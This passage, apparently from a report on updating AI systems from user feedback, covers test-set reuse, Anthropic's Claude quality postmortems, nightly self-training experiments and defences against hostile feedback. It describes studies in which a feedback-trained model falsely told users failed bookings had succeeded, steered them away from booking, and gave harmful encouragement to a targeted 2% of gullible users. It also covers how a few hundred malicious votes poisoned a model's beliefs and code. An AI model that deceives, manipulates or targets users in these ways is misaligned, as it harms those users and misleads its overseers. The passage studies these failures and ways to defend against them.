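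$$n = \frac{H\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

To be accurate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, a single test needs 15,000 items and twelve monthly tests need about 57,000. If the developers never learn the results, the twelve tests need only 27,000.

One testing system has a mode that accepts every change and sends the test result to someone outside the development team. In another mode, it tells developers about failures but asks for a new test set as soon as a version passes. Developers can then use the old set to work on later versions. The system can also raise an alarm after a test set has been used a fixed number of times, such as 32. A company that released a version every five hours, as Cursor did, would reach that number in less than a week.

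A reusable holdout is a test set whose results developers see only in a restricted form, such as with random noise added, so that they can use it many times without fitting their models to it. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) applies a related idea to medical software. Developers learn only whether a modification passed, and the method accounts for the fact that successive versions are often very similar. *BRIDGE* notes that such methods protect a test set over many uses but do not by themselves determine whether to release a particular update.

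Fresh data are simpler to interpret. After the engineers have finalized the candidate, the company can draw a new sample of recent requests, with users' permission, and have people or a checked judge assess both versions. Feng and colleagues likewise use only data collected after the manufacturer has proposed a version. If the candidate fails and the engineers repair it, Zhang and colleagues require either new data or a plan made in advance for repeated testing.

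Fresh samples cost money every month, and they may miss an old failure that no recent question has triggered. A company therefore still needs a fixed list of known failures, like the one Amazon kept for Alexa. But passing it is weak evidence of overall quality, because the engineers know what is on it.

### Anthropic's quality faults in 2025 and 2026

Two accounts from Anthropic describe faults that users noticed but the company's tests largely missed. Learning from user feedback did not cause these faults, but an update trained on feedback has to pass the same kinds of test.

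Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers August and early September of that year. The first fault began on 5 August and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, initially 0.8%, to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the fault worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of the model's requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had repeated trouble because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

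The other two faults began in late August. One was a wrong setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The other appeared when a change to the code that picks each next piece of text exposed a fault in another program, which sometimes discarded the most probable choice. Anthropic's engineers had earlier added a workaround that happened to hide this fault, and they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause.

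Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked some outputs by hand and released changes to a small group first. It admits that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also too noisy. At first, 0.8% of requests were misrouted. Even if all of them had failed, the average score would have dropped by only 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error of the 2,000-item test described earlier. A test run on correctly configured servers would have shown no drop.

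Complaints were also hard to interpret at first. Suppose Sorrel's users write 70,000 letters a day and complain about 350 of them. A fault in 0.8% of letters affects 560, and if 5% of those lead to an extra complaint, the daily total rises by 28, but chance alone can move it by about 37 either way. Over two weeks, the extra 392 complaints would stand out against chance variation of about 140, provided nothing else had changed. Anthropic began its investigation in late August, after the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

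By the time it published this account, the company had developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It said it would also run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use. In spring 2026 it had to explain another series of complaints, this time about changes to Claude Code and related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three decisions:

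| Change | What testing found before release | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default, to reduce waiting | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits | 7 April |
| 26 March: clear old reasoning after an idle hour | No fault found | 10 April |
| 16 April: tell the model to write shorter messages | No regression in the evaluations used | 20 April |

Anthropic's evaluations did show a loss of capability in the first of the three cases, although InfoQ (2026) reports that they caught none of the problems. Anthropic accepted that loss in exchange for speed, but users later said they preferred the more capable setting. A more precise test would not have settled the choice, because the company had misjudged how large a loss its users would accept.

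The second change was meant to remove earlier reasoning once, but a bug removed it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. A test made up of short, uninterrupted sessions could not have caught it, however many items the test had.

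Anthropic tested the third change internally for weeks. After users complained, it tried removing individual lines from the model's instructions and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. A paired test can detect a drop of three points with about 900 items if 10% of outcomes change, so the earlier tests probably missed the drop because they measured the wrong things. One of many evaluations may show a drop by chance, and Anthropic gives no margin of error, but chance is a less likely explanation when both models show the same drop.

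Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions and to have more of its staff use the same version as customers. Changes that might reduce intelligence will go through a trial period and a gradual release. Anthropic says that users who sent specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the faults. According to InfoQ, one user, Stella Laurenzo, published an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls.

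## A small model that learned every night for a year

Most experiments on learning from feedback cover only a few updates, too few to show whether small errors build up. In *Learning through Discernment*, a preprint dated November 2026, Sirisilp Kongsilp let small language models retrain themselves every night, some for a simulated year. A model that learned only from real successes became good at its task and stayed good. Models that judged their own work improved for about a week and then lost nearly everything. Others collapsed after one night because they had learned from failures that users had politely thanked them for. Every run limited the amount of training per night, but this did not prevent these declines.

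### The nightly loop

Kongsilp chose two small versions of Qwen3, an open model, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Both can run on a phone or laptop, so users' reactions need not leave the device. The original weights stayed frozen, and training changed only a small adapter.

Each simulated day, the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts to accept as lessons. At night, a program trained the adapter for at most 40 steps to imitate the accepted attempts and recent lessons from earlier nights. Kongsilp completed 127 runs of up to 365 days each, with about 351,000 attempts in all, and mainly varied the judge.

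Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model reads a request, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, then searches, browses and buys something. Its score, from 0 to 100, depends on how well the product matches the request. If it has bought nothing after 15 steps, it scores zero. The model was regularly tested on 50 requests that it never trained on.

Before training, the 0.6-billion-parameter model bought something in only 19% of exam tasks, and its purchases scored 67 on average, for an overall score of about 13. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it had learned to finish a purchase but not to choose better products. It bought something in 99% of tasks, and its purchases scored 63 on average, for an overall score of about 62.

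### Results by judge

The table shows exam scores for the main judges. A model that never learned stayed at about 14.

| Judge | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome (one year-long run) | 64 on day 14 | 61 on day 365 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user (five runs) | Peak of 52 around day 6 | 5 on day 365 |
| Reader that mistook polite thanks for success (five runs) | 55 and 57 on day 14, three runs at 0–3 | Not continued |
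| Stricter reader (five runs) | 53–60 on day 14, one run at 0 | 9–22 on day 60, one run at 0 |

At first, the runs that judged themselves learned almost as fast as those with true outcomes. In a separate two-week experiment, models that judged themselves without hearing the user averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14. Those that heard the user did no better, falling from 45 to 23. Over a year the decline never reversed, and three of the five runs ended at zero.

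Between 17% and 47% of the lessons in the self-judged runs were failures. This probably contributed to the decline, but the share of failures did not clearly differ between the better and worse self-judged runs. The comparison with runs judged by true outcomes is also flawed, because those runs had no retries. In runs with other kinds of judge, the model got a second try whenever the judge rejected a shopping attempt, and a successful retry added an extra kind of training. This may account for part of the difference.

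### Polite reactions to failure

Kongsilp also built a separate small model that classified attempts as successful or not based on users' reactions. Its input excluded the purchase itself, and training did not change it, so the shopping model could not influence its classifications.

The first version of the reader worked fairly well with simulated users who reacted plainly. Kongsilp then introduced users who sometimes gave up politely, settled for a poor result or moved on without comment. One user asked for loafers, got nothing, and left after writing "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The second version gave this reaction the top score, with 92% confidence.

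Three of the five runs with that reader accepted one to three such failures on the first night. By the next morning their exam scores had fallen to between 0 and 3, and the scores never recovered.

A collapse like this is hard to escape, because a reader's mistakes matter more as the model gets worse. If a reader accepts half of all successful attempts and a small fixed share of failures, failures make up a larger share of the lessons as the model succeeds less often.

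| Attempts that succeed | Failed lessons, if the reader accepts 5% of failures | Failed lessons, if it accepts 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 47% | 15% |
| 1% | 91% | 66% |

The reader makes the same kinds of mistake in every row, but when a model rarely succeeds, the reader has few successes to accept. In the three collapsed runs, at least 96% of all lessons were failures.

The third version of the reader first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict was good. On reactions recorded in the earlier runs, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. The extra caution also reduced the share of plain acceptances it recognised from 70% to 59%.

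Even a very accurate reader can accept a failed attempt on the first night, because most attempts that night are failures. If 25 of the 30 attempts fail and the reader accepts 1% of failures, there is a 22% chance that it accepts at least one. In one of the five runs with the stricter reader, the reader accepted a polite farewell on the first night, and that run stayed at zero for all 60 days.

Using a larger model to read users' reactions might not solve the problem. Kongsilp used a 32-billion-parameter model to label the training data for the second and third versions and to write examples of difficult reactions. When the large model later labelled its own examples, it mislabelled about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic ones as approval.

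### Good lessons that came too rarely

The other four runs with the stricter reader scored 53–60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by runs judged by true outcomes. They then fell to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures.

These runs learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 in the runs with true outcomes. The reader rarely saw a clear enough verdict, so the model learned from only 10–13% of its successes. Having so few lessons may have caused the decline, but some earlier runs kept their gains for two weeks with no more than seven lessons in total. Kongsilp suggests limiting a run with true outcomes to two lessons a day to test whether a shortage of lessons is enough to cause the decline by itself.

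### Customers who could not check the result

In the shop, the simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also used $\tau^2$-bench, a customer-service test in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer cannot see. Google's Gemini 3 Flash simulated the customer.

One customer asked the model to cancel all their upcoming flights. The model failed, but the customer mistakenly believed it had succeeded, thanked it warmly and wrote that this was all they needed. The reader correctly judged that the customer was satisfied, scoring the reaction 100 with 99% confidence, so the failed attempt became a lesson.

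Across the runs, 80% of the accepted conversations were failures. In the three runs where the larger model learned from them, the share of exam tasks it completed fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. The smaller model accepted about as few conversations, but its share fell less, from 21% to 15%.

Here too, the models got worse even when they learned from true outcomes. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 13% when it learned only from real successes. About three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where small models succeed most often. Its success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks, but fell from 11% to 6% in retail and from 32% to 10% in telecoms, which it never practised. The exams were small, so the retail change could be noise. The fall in telecoms is more convincing because it appeared in all six runs with true outcomes, across both model sizes. A company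 that trains only on successes could therefore make its assistant better at easy requests and worse at others.

### How strongly bad lessons predicted collapse

Kongsilp pooled 97 two-week shopping runs and compared the share of failures among each run's lessons with its final exam score. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a higher share of failures always went with a lower score. Excluding the runs judged by true outcomes, which all had clean lessons and high scores, the correlation was −0.61.

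The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures to learn from. The first night is a better test, since all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a reader, seven accepted a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never accepted a lesson.

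This is still not a controlled experiment. A reader that accepts a failure on the first night is likely to accept more later, so a bad first lesson may be partly a sign of a bad reader. Adding one known failure to the first night of randomly chosen runs would show how much damage a single bad lesson does.

### Why limits on training did not help

The base model stayed frozen, the adapter was small, and the program ran at most 40 training steps a night. None of these limits capped the total change over a year, when training could run for up to 14,600 steps. Part of the training on retries measured change from a reference model, but the program reset that reference every morning, so change could accumulate as it could in Alexa's router.

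However, accumulation cannot explain the runs in which one night of permitted training left the model unable to finish a purchase. With true outcomes and the same limits, the score rose by almost 50 points within a week. The limits restricted how much the model trained but did not affect whether the lessons were good. A tighter limit would probably have slowed both the damage and the improvement.

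Kongsilp also tried three other adapter designs to protect earlier learning. The first halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, every four days. The second added a new adapter every two days and froze the older ones, and the third did the same with smaller and smaller adapters. With the model judging itself, all three designs and the ordinary one scored 46–53 on day 7 and 26–38 on day 14. Smaller training steps did not stop the decline in the first design, even though its learning rate had fallen to an eighth of its original value by day 14.

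The results do not rule out every kind of bound. Kongsilp did not test a limit on the total distance from a fixed version or a penalty on changes to unrelated behaviour. Either might have prevented some of the slower losses, such as the one in telecoms.

### The exams did not block updates

The exams recorded each decline, but the model used its new adapter the next day regardless of the result. So nobody knows whether a regression gate with rollback would have prevented the collapses.

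A gate would probably have caught the sudden collapses, since an untrained model finished about 10 purchases in the 50-task exam and a collapsed one finished about two. Recovery would have required both restoring the previous adapter and deleting that night's bad lessons from the store of recent examples.

The slow decline would have been harder to catch. The four runs with the stricter reader lost about 40 points in 46 nights, an average of less than one point a night, and each exam task was worth two points. A gate that compared each version with the previous night's would have passed many of these updates. Comparing each version with the best earlier one would eventually have revealed the loss, and stopping on day 14 would have preserved the score.

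Small exams can also trigger false alarms. In *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026), a gate rolled back an update whenever an agent's score on a set of 20 tasks dropped. But scores also fell between two passes when the agents had not changed, from 45% to 40%, 60% to 45% and 55% to 30%. Kongsilp's exams had more tasks and always used the model's most probable choices, which should make their scores steadier.

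Other experiments suggest that the timing of a gate matters too. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained models to solve programming problems, with a program checking every answer. In one run, the share of problems a 7-billion-parameter model solved rose from 25% to 81% in 50 training steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200. Such collapses happened even though the feedback was correct, and penalties on changes to the model did not prevent them.

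Lin then divided training into ten rounds of 20 steps. A gate between rounds raised a 3-billion-parameter model's final success rate from 4.9% to 9.5%, but made no clear difference for the 7-billion-parameter model, which reached 13.8% with it and 11.8% without. The collapse usually began around step 17, so the model was already damaged when it reached the gate at the end of a round. The larger model's final rate rose to 22.2%, in only three runs, when Lin carried forward the best version from each round and stopped the next round soon after the step where that version had appeared. For nightly learning, this suggests saving and testing several versions during the night instead of only the last.

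The most encouraging result for gates is in *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from Fastino Labs that retrains small models on failures labelled by a person or another model. The system rejects any update that breaks more than two previously correct examples in a test set. It improved or preserved performance in all seven simulated scenarios, while plain retraining lost up to 43 points. But the system also selects and balances its training data, so the result does not show how much the gate contributed. The tests also did not cover months of nightly updates.

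### How far the results apply to larger assistants

Kongsilp worked alone, and most comparisons rest on three to five runs. Only one run with true outcomes lasted a year. The data and code are public, so others can check the analysis or repeat the experiments.

A model can lose a narrow skill like finishing a purchase all at once. Writing a good letter depends on many skills, so one bad lesson might do less damage, though the damage would be harder to see. Larger models may also judge their own work better, and an assistant that learns from thousands of lessons a night would give each one much less weight. Consistent errors would remain, though, because users who politely thank Sorrel for bad letters could supply thousands of bad lessons.

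All the users were simulated, and none misled the model on purpose. Kongsilp designed the shoppers and built the stricter reader after seeing how the previous one had failed. The stricter reader's labelling guide included an example almost identical to the polite farewell about the loafers. The customer-service test is more independent, because Kongsilp did not design its customers.

Simulated feedback can also be unrealistically helpful. In their August 2026 paper, Li and colleagues checked whether feedback was relevant, well supported, specific and possible to act on. In their simulated conversations, 97% of first feedback messages met all four criteria, compared with 50% in logs of real users.

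### Limiting where a lesson applies

Li and colleagues use two adapters to try to control which requests a lesson affects. One receives requirements, which any valid answer must meet, and the other receives optional refinements. The rest of a user's message, including thanks without a requested change, doesn't update either adapter.

This rule avoids the mistake that ruined Kongsilp's runs. When a customer thanks the assistant for a cancellation that actually failed, the assistant does not learn to repeat the failure. It does not learn to fix it either, because the customer never noticed.

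The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 sorted real users' feedback on answers from GPT models. It labelled 19% of the parts as requirements and 43% as refinements, and the other 38% produced no update. A separate model confirmed about 84% of the requirement labels in a sample, so roughly one in six may not have belonged in the default behaviour.

The first adapter learns the requirements. At each piece of text, training compares three sets of probabilities: the adapted model's, $p$; the original model's when it can see the user's requirement, $p_H$; and the original model's when it cannot, $p_B$. Training reduces

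$$D(p\,\|\,p_H) + 0.5\,D(p\,\|\,p_B).$$

The minimum is proportional to $p_H^{2/3}\,p_B^{1/3}$, a compromise weighted towards the corrected behaviour. If the original model would choose a word 1% of the time and seeing the requirement raises this to 90%, the training target is about 48%. The second term therefore protects old behaviour, but it also weakens corrections to strong habits.

The second adapter learns the refinements. It reads the request and the first adapter's answer, then either keeps the answer or suggests a specific change, which the first adapter carries out. For Sorrel, the comment "too stiff" might make letters to a landlord warmer without affecting formal complaints.

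Li and colleagues trained two models on 15,000 examples of real feedback. These are the results for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters:

| Version | Following instructions | Open-ended answers | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.55% | 44.51% | 62.32% |
| Full system | 86.44% | 47.68% | 62.15% |
| Requirements and refinements in one adapter | 82.94% | 44.63% | 62.19% |
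| Second adapter never taught to keep an answer | 72.18% | 46.38% | 59.47% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on rewritten answers | 81.81% | 43.37% | 61.68% |

With the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3, the full system raised instruction following, which most of the feedback concerned, by 3.8 points and lowered the knowledge score by only 0.11. On the 8-billion-parameter model, putting both kinds of lesson into one adapter removed nearly all the gains, which supports keeping them separate.

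Ordinary fine-tuning made both models slightly worse than the originals, but it also used a learning rate 25 times higher and four times as many passes through the data, so larger updates could explain part of the decline. A third method learned from users' whole messages at a tenth of the full system's learning rate and scored even lower, with 79.82% on instructions and 60.47% on knowledge. A low learning rate was not enough to prevent harm, although this method also lacked the term that keeps the model near its original behaviour.

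The stable knowledge score is weak evidence that lessons affect only the situations they were meant for. The version with one adapter did not separate requirements from refinements, yet its knowledge score was just as good. The test consists of exam questions, so an unwanted change of tone would not affect the score. In the runs with the 14-billion-parameter model, the second adapter did not change any of the test answers.

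The clearest sign of a lesson spreading too far is the lower score of the version that never learned to leave an answer unchanged. It scored 14 points below the full system on instructions, probably because it kept adding refinements that broke the user's explicit requirements. A more direct test would be to train the model on a preference expressed in one situation and measure how often it appears in others. For example, Sorrel could learn from complaints about stiff letters to landlords, and evaluators could then check the tone of its legal notices.

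Li and colleagues also tried two rounds of learning on simulated feedback, the second using reactions to the updated model. The average score rose from 49.2 to 53.1 and then to 54.9. Kongsilp's self-judging models also improved over their first few updates, so two rounds are too few to tell whether selective learning would keep working for a year.

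## Feedback from hostile and easily influenced users

None of Kongsilp's simulated users tried to mislead the model, but real users sometimes do. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. It soon posted racist and sexist messages, including a denial of the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. The usual account, repeated in TechRadar's *Meta is asking the public for help with its chatbot*, is that Tay learned from its users and that a large number of hateful messages distorted its responses. Microsoft's first statement, quoted by Ingram (2016), supports this account: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." But the company later blamed a "coordinated attack" on a "specific vulnerability", which The Next Web (2016) noted it did not identify. Tay may have been retrained on hostile messages, or it may simply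 have repeated or stored what people typed. Because of this uncertainty, the case is weak evidence of what hostile feedback does in training, though it is good evidence that people will attack a public chatbot.

Two later experiments are more informative. In one, a few hundred malicious votes changed which claims a small model endorsed. In the other, a model learned to give harmful advice to a susceptible 2% of users while treating everyone else well. Standard tests barely detected either change.

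### BlenderBot 3 and its trolls

In August 2022 Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, to adults in the United States. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and explain a thumbs-down by choosing a reason such as "off topic" or "rude". *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that Meta would train on this feedback in large batches instead of updating the chatbot as people talked to it. This meant the researchers could filter the feedback first.

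Meta AI's announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), reports that users flagged only 0.11% of replies as inappropriate in the first few days. Paid raters later judged a sample from the first three and a half months and found 1.1% inappropriate. Most users never voted, so the low complaint rate was poor evidence that faults were rare.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 228,000 of these conversations. They classed a conversation as adversarial if an automatic safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter met that test. The chatbot's replies were inappropriate 2.4% of the time in adversarial conversations and 0.6% in the others.

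People who were hostile in conversation did not necessarily vote dishonestly. In adversarial conversations, raters approved of 81% of the replies that users had liked and 77% of those without a vote, so a like was still slightly informative. Ordinary users' complaints were also unreliable. Raters approved of 53% of all the replies that users had marked as nonsensical.

### Finding unreliable users

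In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways to filter feedback from hostile users. They built training sets of about 200 messages, each labelled safe or unsafe by a simulated user. "Helpers" labelled messages correctly, while "trolls" mislabelled them in various ways.

The program splits the messages into parts. For each part, it trains a classifier on the other parts and compares the classifier's predictions with the users' labels. One disagreement may be the classifier's mistake, but a user with many disagreements is suspect. The program can drop only the disputed labels, drop everything from suspect users, or drop everything from the worst users and only the disputed labels from the rest.

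The table shows how often the final classifier was wrong. Except in the first column, half the users were trolls.

| Filter | No trolls | Trolls reverse 80% of labels | Trolls label everything safe | Trolls submit only veiled abuse, labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Drop disputed labels | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Drop suspect users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Combine both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
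| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

The combined filter removed most of the damage from trolls who reversed labels, but it increased the damage when trolls submitted only veiled abuse. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of veiled abuse, so the classifier probably had little information for detecting the trolls' false labels. A filter that checks users against one another works only if some honest users have voted on similar material.

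The gain was smaller on BlenderBot's real votes. Xu and colleagues report that dropping suspect users raised a reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on about 23,000 labels from paid raters reached 88.8%, although users had cast about 94,000 votes. The test also used raters' labels, which favoured the second model, but paying for some independent judgements still appears to have helped much more than filtering the votes.

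Meta's improved chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, gave good replies 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the original. Its training used raters' labels and existing safety datasets as well as users' votes, so the improvement does not show how much filtering contributed.

Tests on a smaller version show how an average can hide a failure with hostile users. Training on the reward model's verdicts raised the share of replies it approved from 83.3% to 90.4%, but the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers then trained the model to change the subject in unsafe conversations but not in safe ones. Safe replies rose to 99.6%, and the approval rate stayed at 90.4%. Teaching it one stock reply for unsafe conversations, without examples of when not to use it, had cut the approval rate to 39.7%.

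BlenderBot is now mainly of historical interest, because current assistants are far more capable. Ju and colleagues also left open whether errors would build up over repeated rounds of training. Meta released the conversations to other researchers, but its own later work on hearts relied on mostly unfiltered data.

### What one user's votes can change

Companies often assume that thousands of honest votes will outweigh those of one malicious user. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their simulated attacker could write prompts and vote on the replies, like any other user, but could not write the replies or access the training system. The researchers mixed the attacker's votes with ordinary feedback from a public dataset and used them to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. They then tested the model with ordinary questions on the same subject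 as the attacker's prompts.

When 200 of the 2,000 examples in a set were malicious, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice tests, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a regression gate that relied on such a test would probably have passed the model.

The effect was mostly weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With the same amount of malicious feedback, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary test, false content appeared in 16% of open-ended answers when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were malicious, far more than one user could plausibly contribute. The exception was programming, where the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks after only 200 malicious examples. Hillel and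 colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to replace a fact.

Adding honest votes gave little protection. With 100 malicious examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, probably because the ordinary votes concerned other subjects. Similarly, 100 votes from one person about a law firm's address may be only 1% of Sorrel's feedback that month but all of its feedback about that address.

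Both training methods in the experiment used a reference model, but the effect still occurred. The multiple-choice effect was smaller with direct preference optimisation, at 11%, than with the method used in most tests, which learns from single votes.

The attack depends on the company training on votes from ordinary users, keeping the prompts that went with them, and accepting many votes on one subject from the same person. Hillel and colleagues did not attack a live service or test any defences, and they acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not examine. The results show that a large volume of feedback is not a safeguard by itself, but they do not show that any particular assistant is vulnerable.

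### A model that learned whom to mislead

Feedback can also harm a minority of users when nobody is malicious. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on ratings from simulated users. In each round, a program retrained the model, using the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones, then collected new conversations with it.

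In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error. Users could not see the error and gave low ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a habit such as gambling or smoking, and the model learned to encourage the habit because all of them gave high ratings to replies that did so.

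Because not everyone wants such encouragement, the researchers repeated the second test with only 2% of users rewarding it. The others rated sound advice more highly. The model learned to encourage the 2% and gave the rest appropriate advice. It identified the susceptible users from background information in the conversation that described them as gullible or dependent. It also targeted them when the background did not state this directly.

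A small group can have this effect because the model can learn to please it without pleasing everyone else less. Selecting conversations by rating can also magnify the group's influence. If 2% of users give the highest ratings, they can supply up to 32% of the conversations in the top sixteenth (2% out of 6.25%).

The researchers ran two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. The tests did not include the cues that triggered the harmful advice.

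Two remedies gave mixed results. Adding general safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved scores on the public tests, which could have given a developer false confidence. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but none of the four versions of this filter was consistently best. In the booking test, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination.

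The simulated users are the main weakness of this evidence. Williams and colleagues designed them to reward bad behaviour, and they call one of their other settings unrealistic. They found similar harm outside Llama, in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. In the Claude ratings described earlier, potentially distorting conversations received more approval than average. Together, these two results make it plausible that feedback from real people creates the same incentive. Neither shows that a deployed assistant has learned to single out a susceptible 2%.

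### Matching the defence to the harm

These experiments tested only filters, independent labels and added safety data. The case for the other defences below rests mainly on reasoning.

| Defence | Most useful against | Weak against |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each user's influence | One account that casts many votes | Coordinated accounts, susceptible users |
| Agreement among independent users | Isolated malicious votes | Mistakes that most users share |
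| Tests by user group | Harm to a group the company has identified | Harm to other groups |
| Delayed use of feedback | Faults that users discover later | Faults that users never discover |
| Human review of influential examples | Unusual votes on one subject | Bad advice that looks reasonable |

Suppose an attacker needs 100 votes to change what Sorrel says about a law firm. If each account can contribute five votes a month, the attacker needs 20 accounts for one month, or one account for 20 months if old votes stay in the training data. A cap should therefore limit an account's total influence on a subject, not just its votes in one month. Such a cap would not help with the susceptible users in the Llama experiment, since each of them may have voted only once.

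Requiring several users to agree also makes an attack more difficult, provided that their accounts are independent. Twenty accounts that one person opened on the same afternoon should count as one. This check is harder to use against targeted harm, because users outside the targeted group never see the harmful replies. The company would have to show those replies to independent raters, much as Meta did with BlenderBot's.

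Testing each user group separately addresses targeted harm more directly. Suppose an update raises the share of good letters from 90% to 92% for 98% of Sorrel's users but lowers it from 90% to 20% for the other 2%. The overall share rises to 90.6%, so the update passes a test based on the average. A separate test of the smaller group would make the failure obvious within the first few dozen letters.

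Sampling matters even more for rarer harms. By the rule of three, ruling out a harm rate above 1% in the group with 95% confidence takes about 300 conversations without a failure. If the group accounts for 2% of conversations, a random sample would need about 15,000 conversations to include 300 from the group.

It is hard to know which groups to test, because few companies record which users are easily influenced and many people would object to such records. A developer can instead give the model pairs of requests that differ only in the user's background and compare the answers. Williams and colleagues also recommend inspecting outputs on the kinds of conversation used in training, because the model learned its cues from them.

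Delaying the use of feedback would help with the false bookings. If a customer praises the assistant on Monday and discovers on Friday that there is no ticket, a company that waits a week can use the later complaint. The delay also gives staff time to notice coordinated accounts. But it conflicts with Cursor's case for training on fresh data, and it would not help when a user remains grateful for bad advice.

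Reviewers can't read every vote, so they need to find the few that matter most. Sorrel's engineers could retrain a candidate without the votes of the most active accounts on each subject and see which answers change. A reviewer would then read the votes behind the largest changes. A false address is easy to check, but a single conversation in which the assistant gently discourages a booking may look reasonable. The model's written reasoning is also unreliable. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

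### When the minority is right

Caps and agreement filters can suppress feedback from people who have a good reason to disagree. Suppose 1% of Sorrel's users rely on screen readers, which read text aloud, and find letters with tables hard to follow. Most other users like tables, so a classifier trained on everyone's votes predicts that users will approve of them. The screen-reader users keep disagreeing with that prediction, so the filter treats them as trolls, and the next version learns only from people who like tables.

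Filters remove honest feedback even in simpler conditions. In Ju and colleagues' test without trolls, dropping suspect users raised the error rate from 4% to 6%. When half the users were trolls who reversed labels, only 54% of the examples that the combined filter removed were troll data. A cap can also be unfair, because a disability charity that reports 300 faults from one account on behalf of its members is limited as if it were one person with a grudge.

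A company can reduce the problem by separating factual claims from preferences. It can check a law firm's address against a reliable source, however many people voted for the wrong one. A dislike of tables isn't true or false, so the company can store it as a note for the users who expressed it without changing anyone else's letters. Some complaints fit neither category, such as a report that Sorrel is ruder to people with foreign names. The company needs to investigate these even if only a few users make them.

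The company should also compare how often the filter removes votes from different groups. If it removes 3% of all votes but 40% of those from screen-reader users, it is probably removing votes that reflect a shared need rather than an attack. Exempting the group would let attackers evade the filter by posing as members, so someone has to read the rejected votes. At 10,000 votes a month, a 3% removal rate would leave 300 to read.

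## Change plans approved in advance and audit logs

Rules for accepting an update work best if a company sets them before it sees the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers submit these rules in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release the updates it describes without asking again. An audit log lets others check whether the company kept to its plan, and helps engineers find the cause when an update goes wrong.

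### The three parts of an FDA plan

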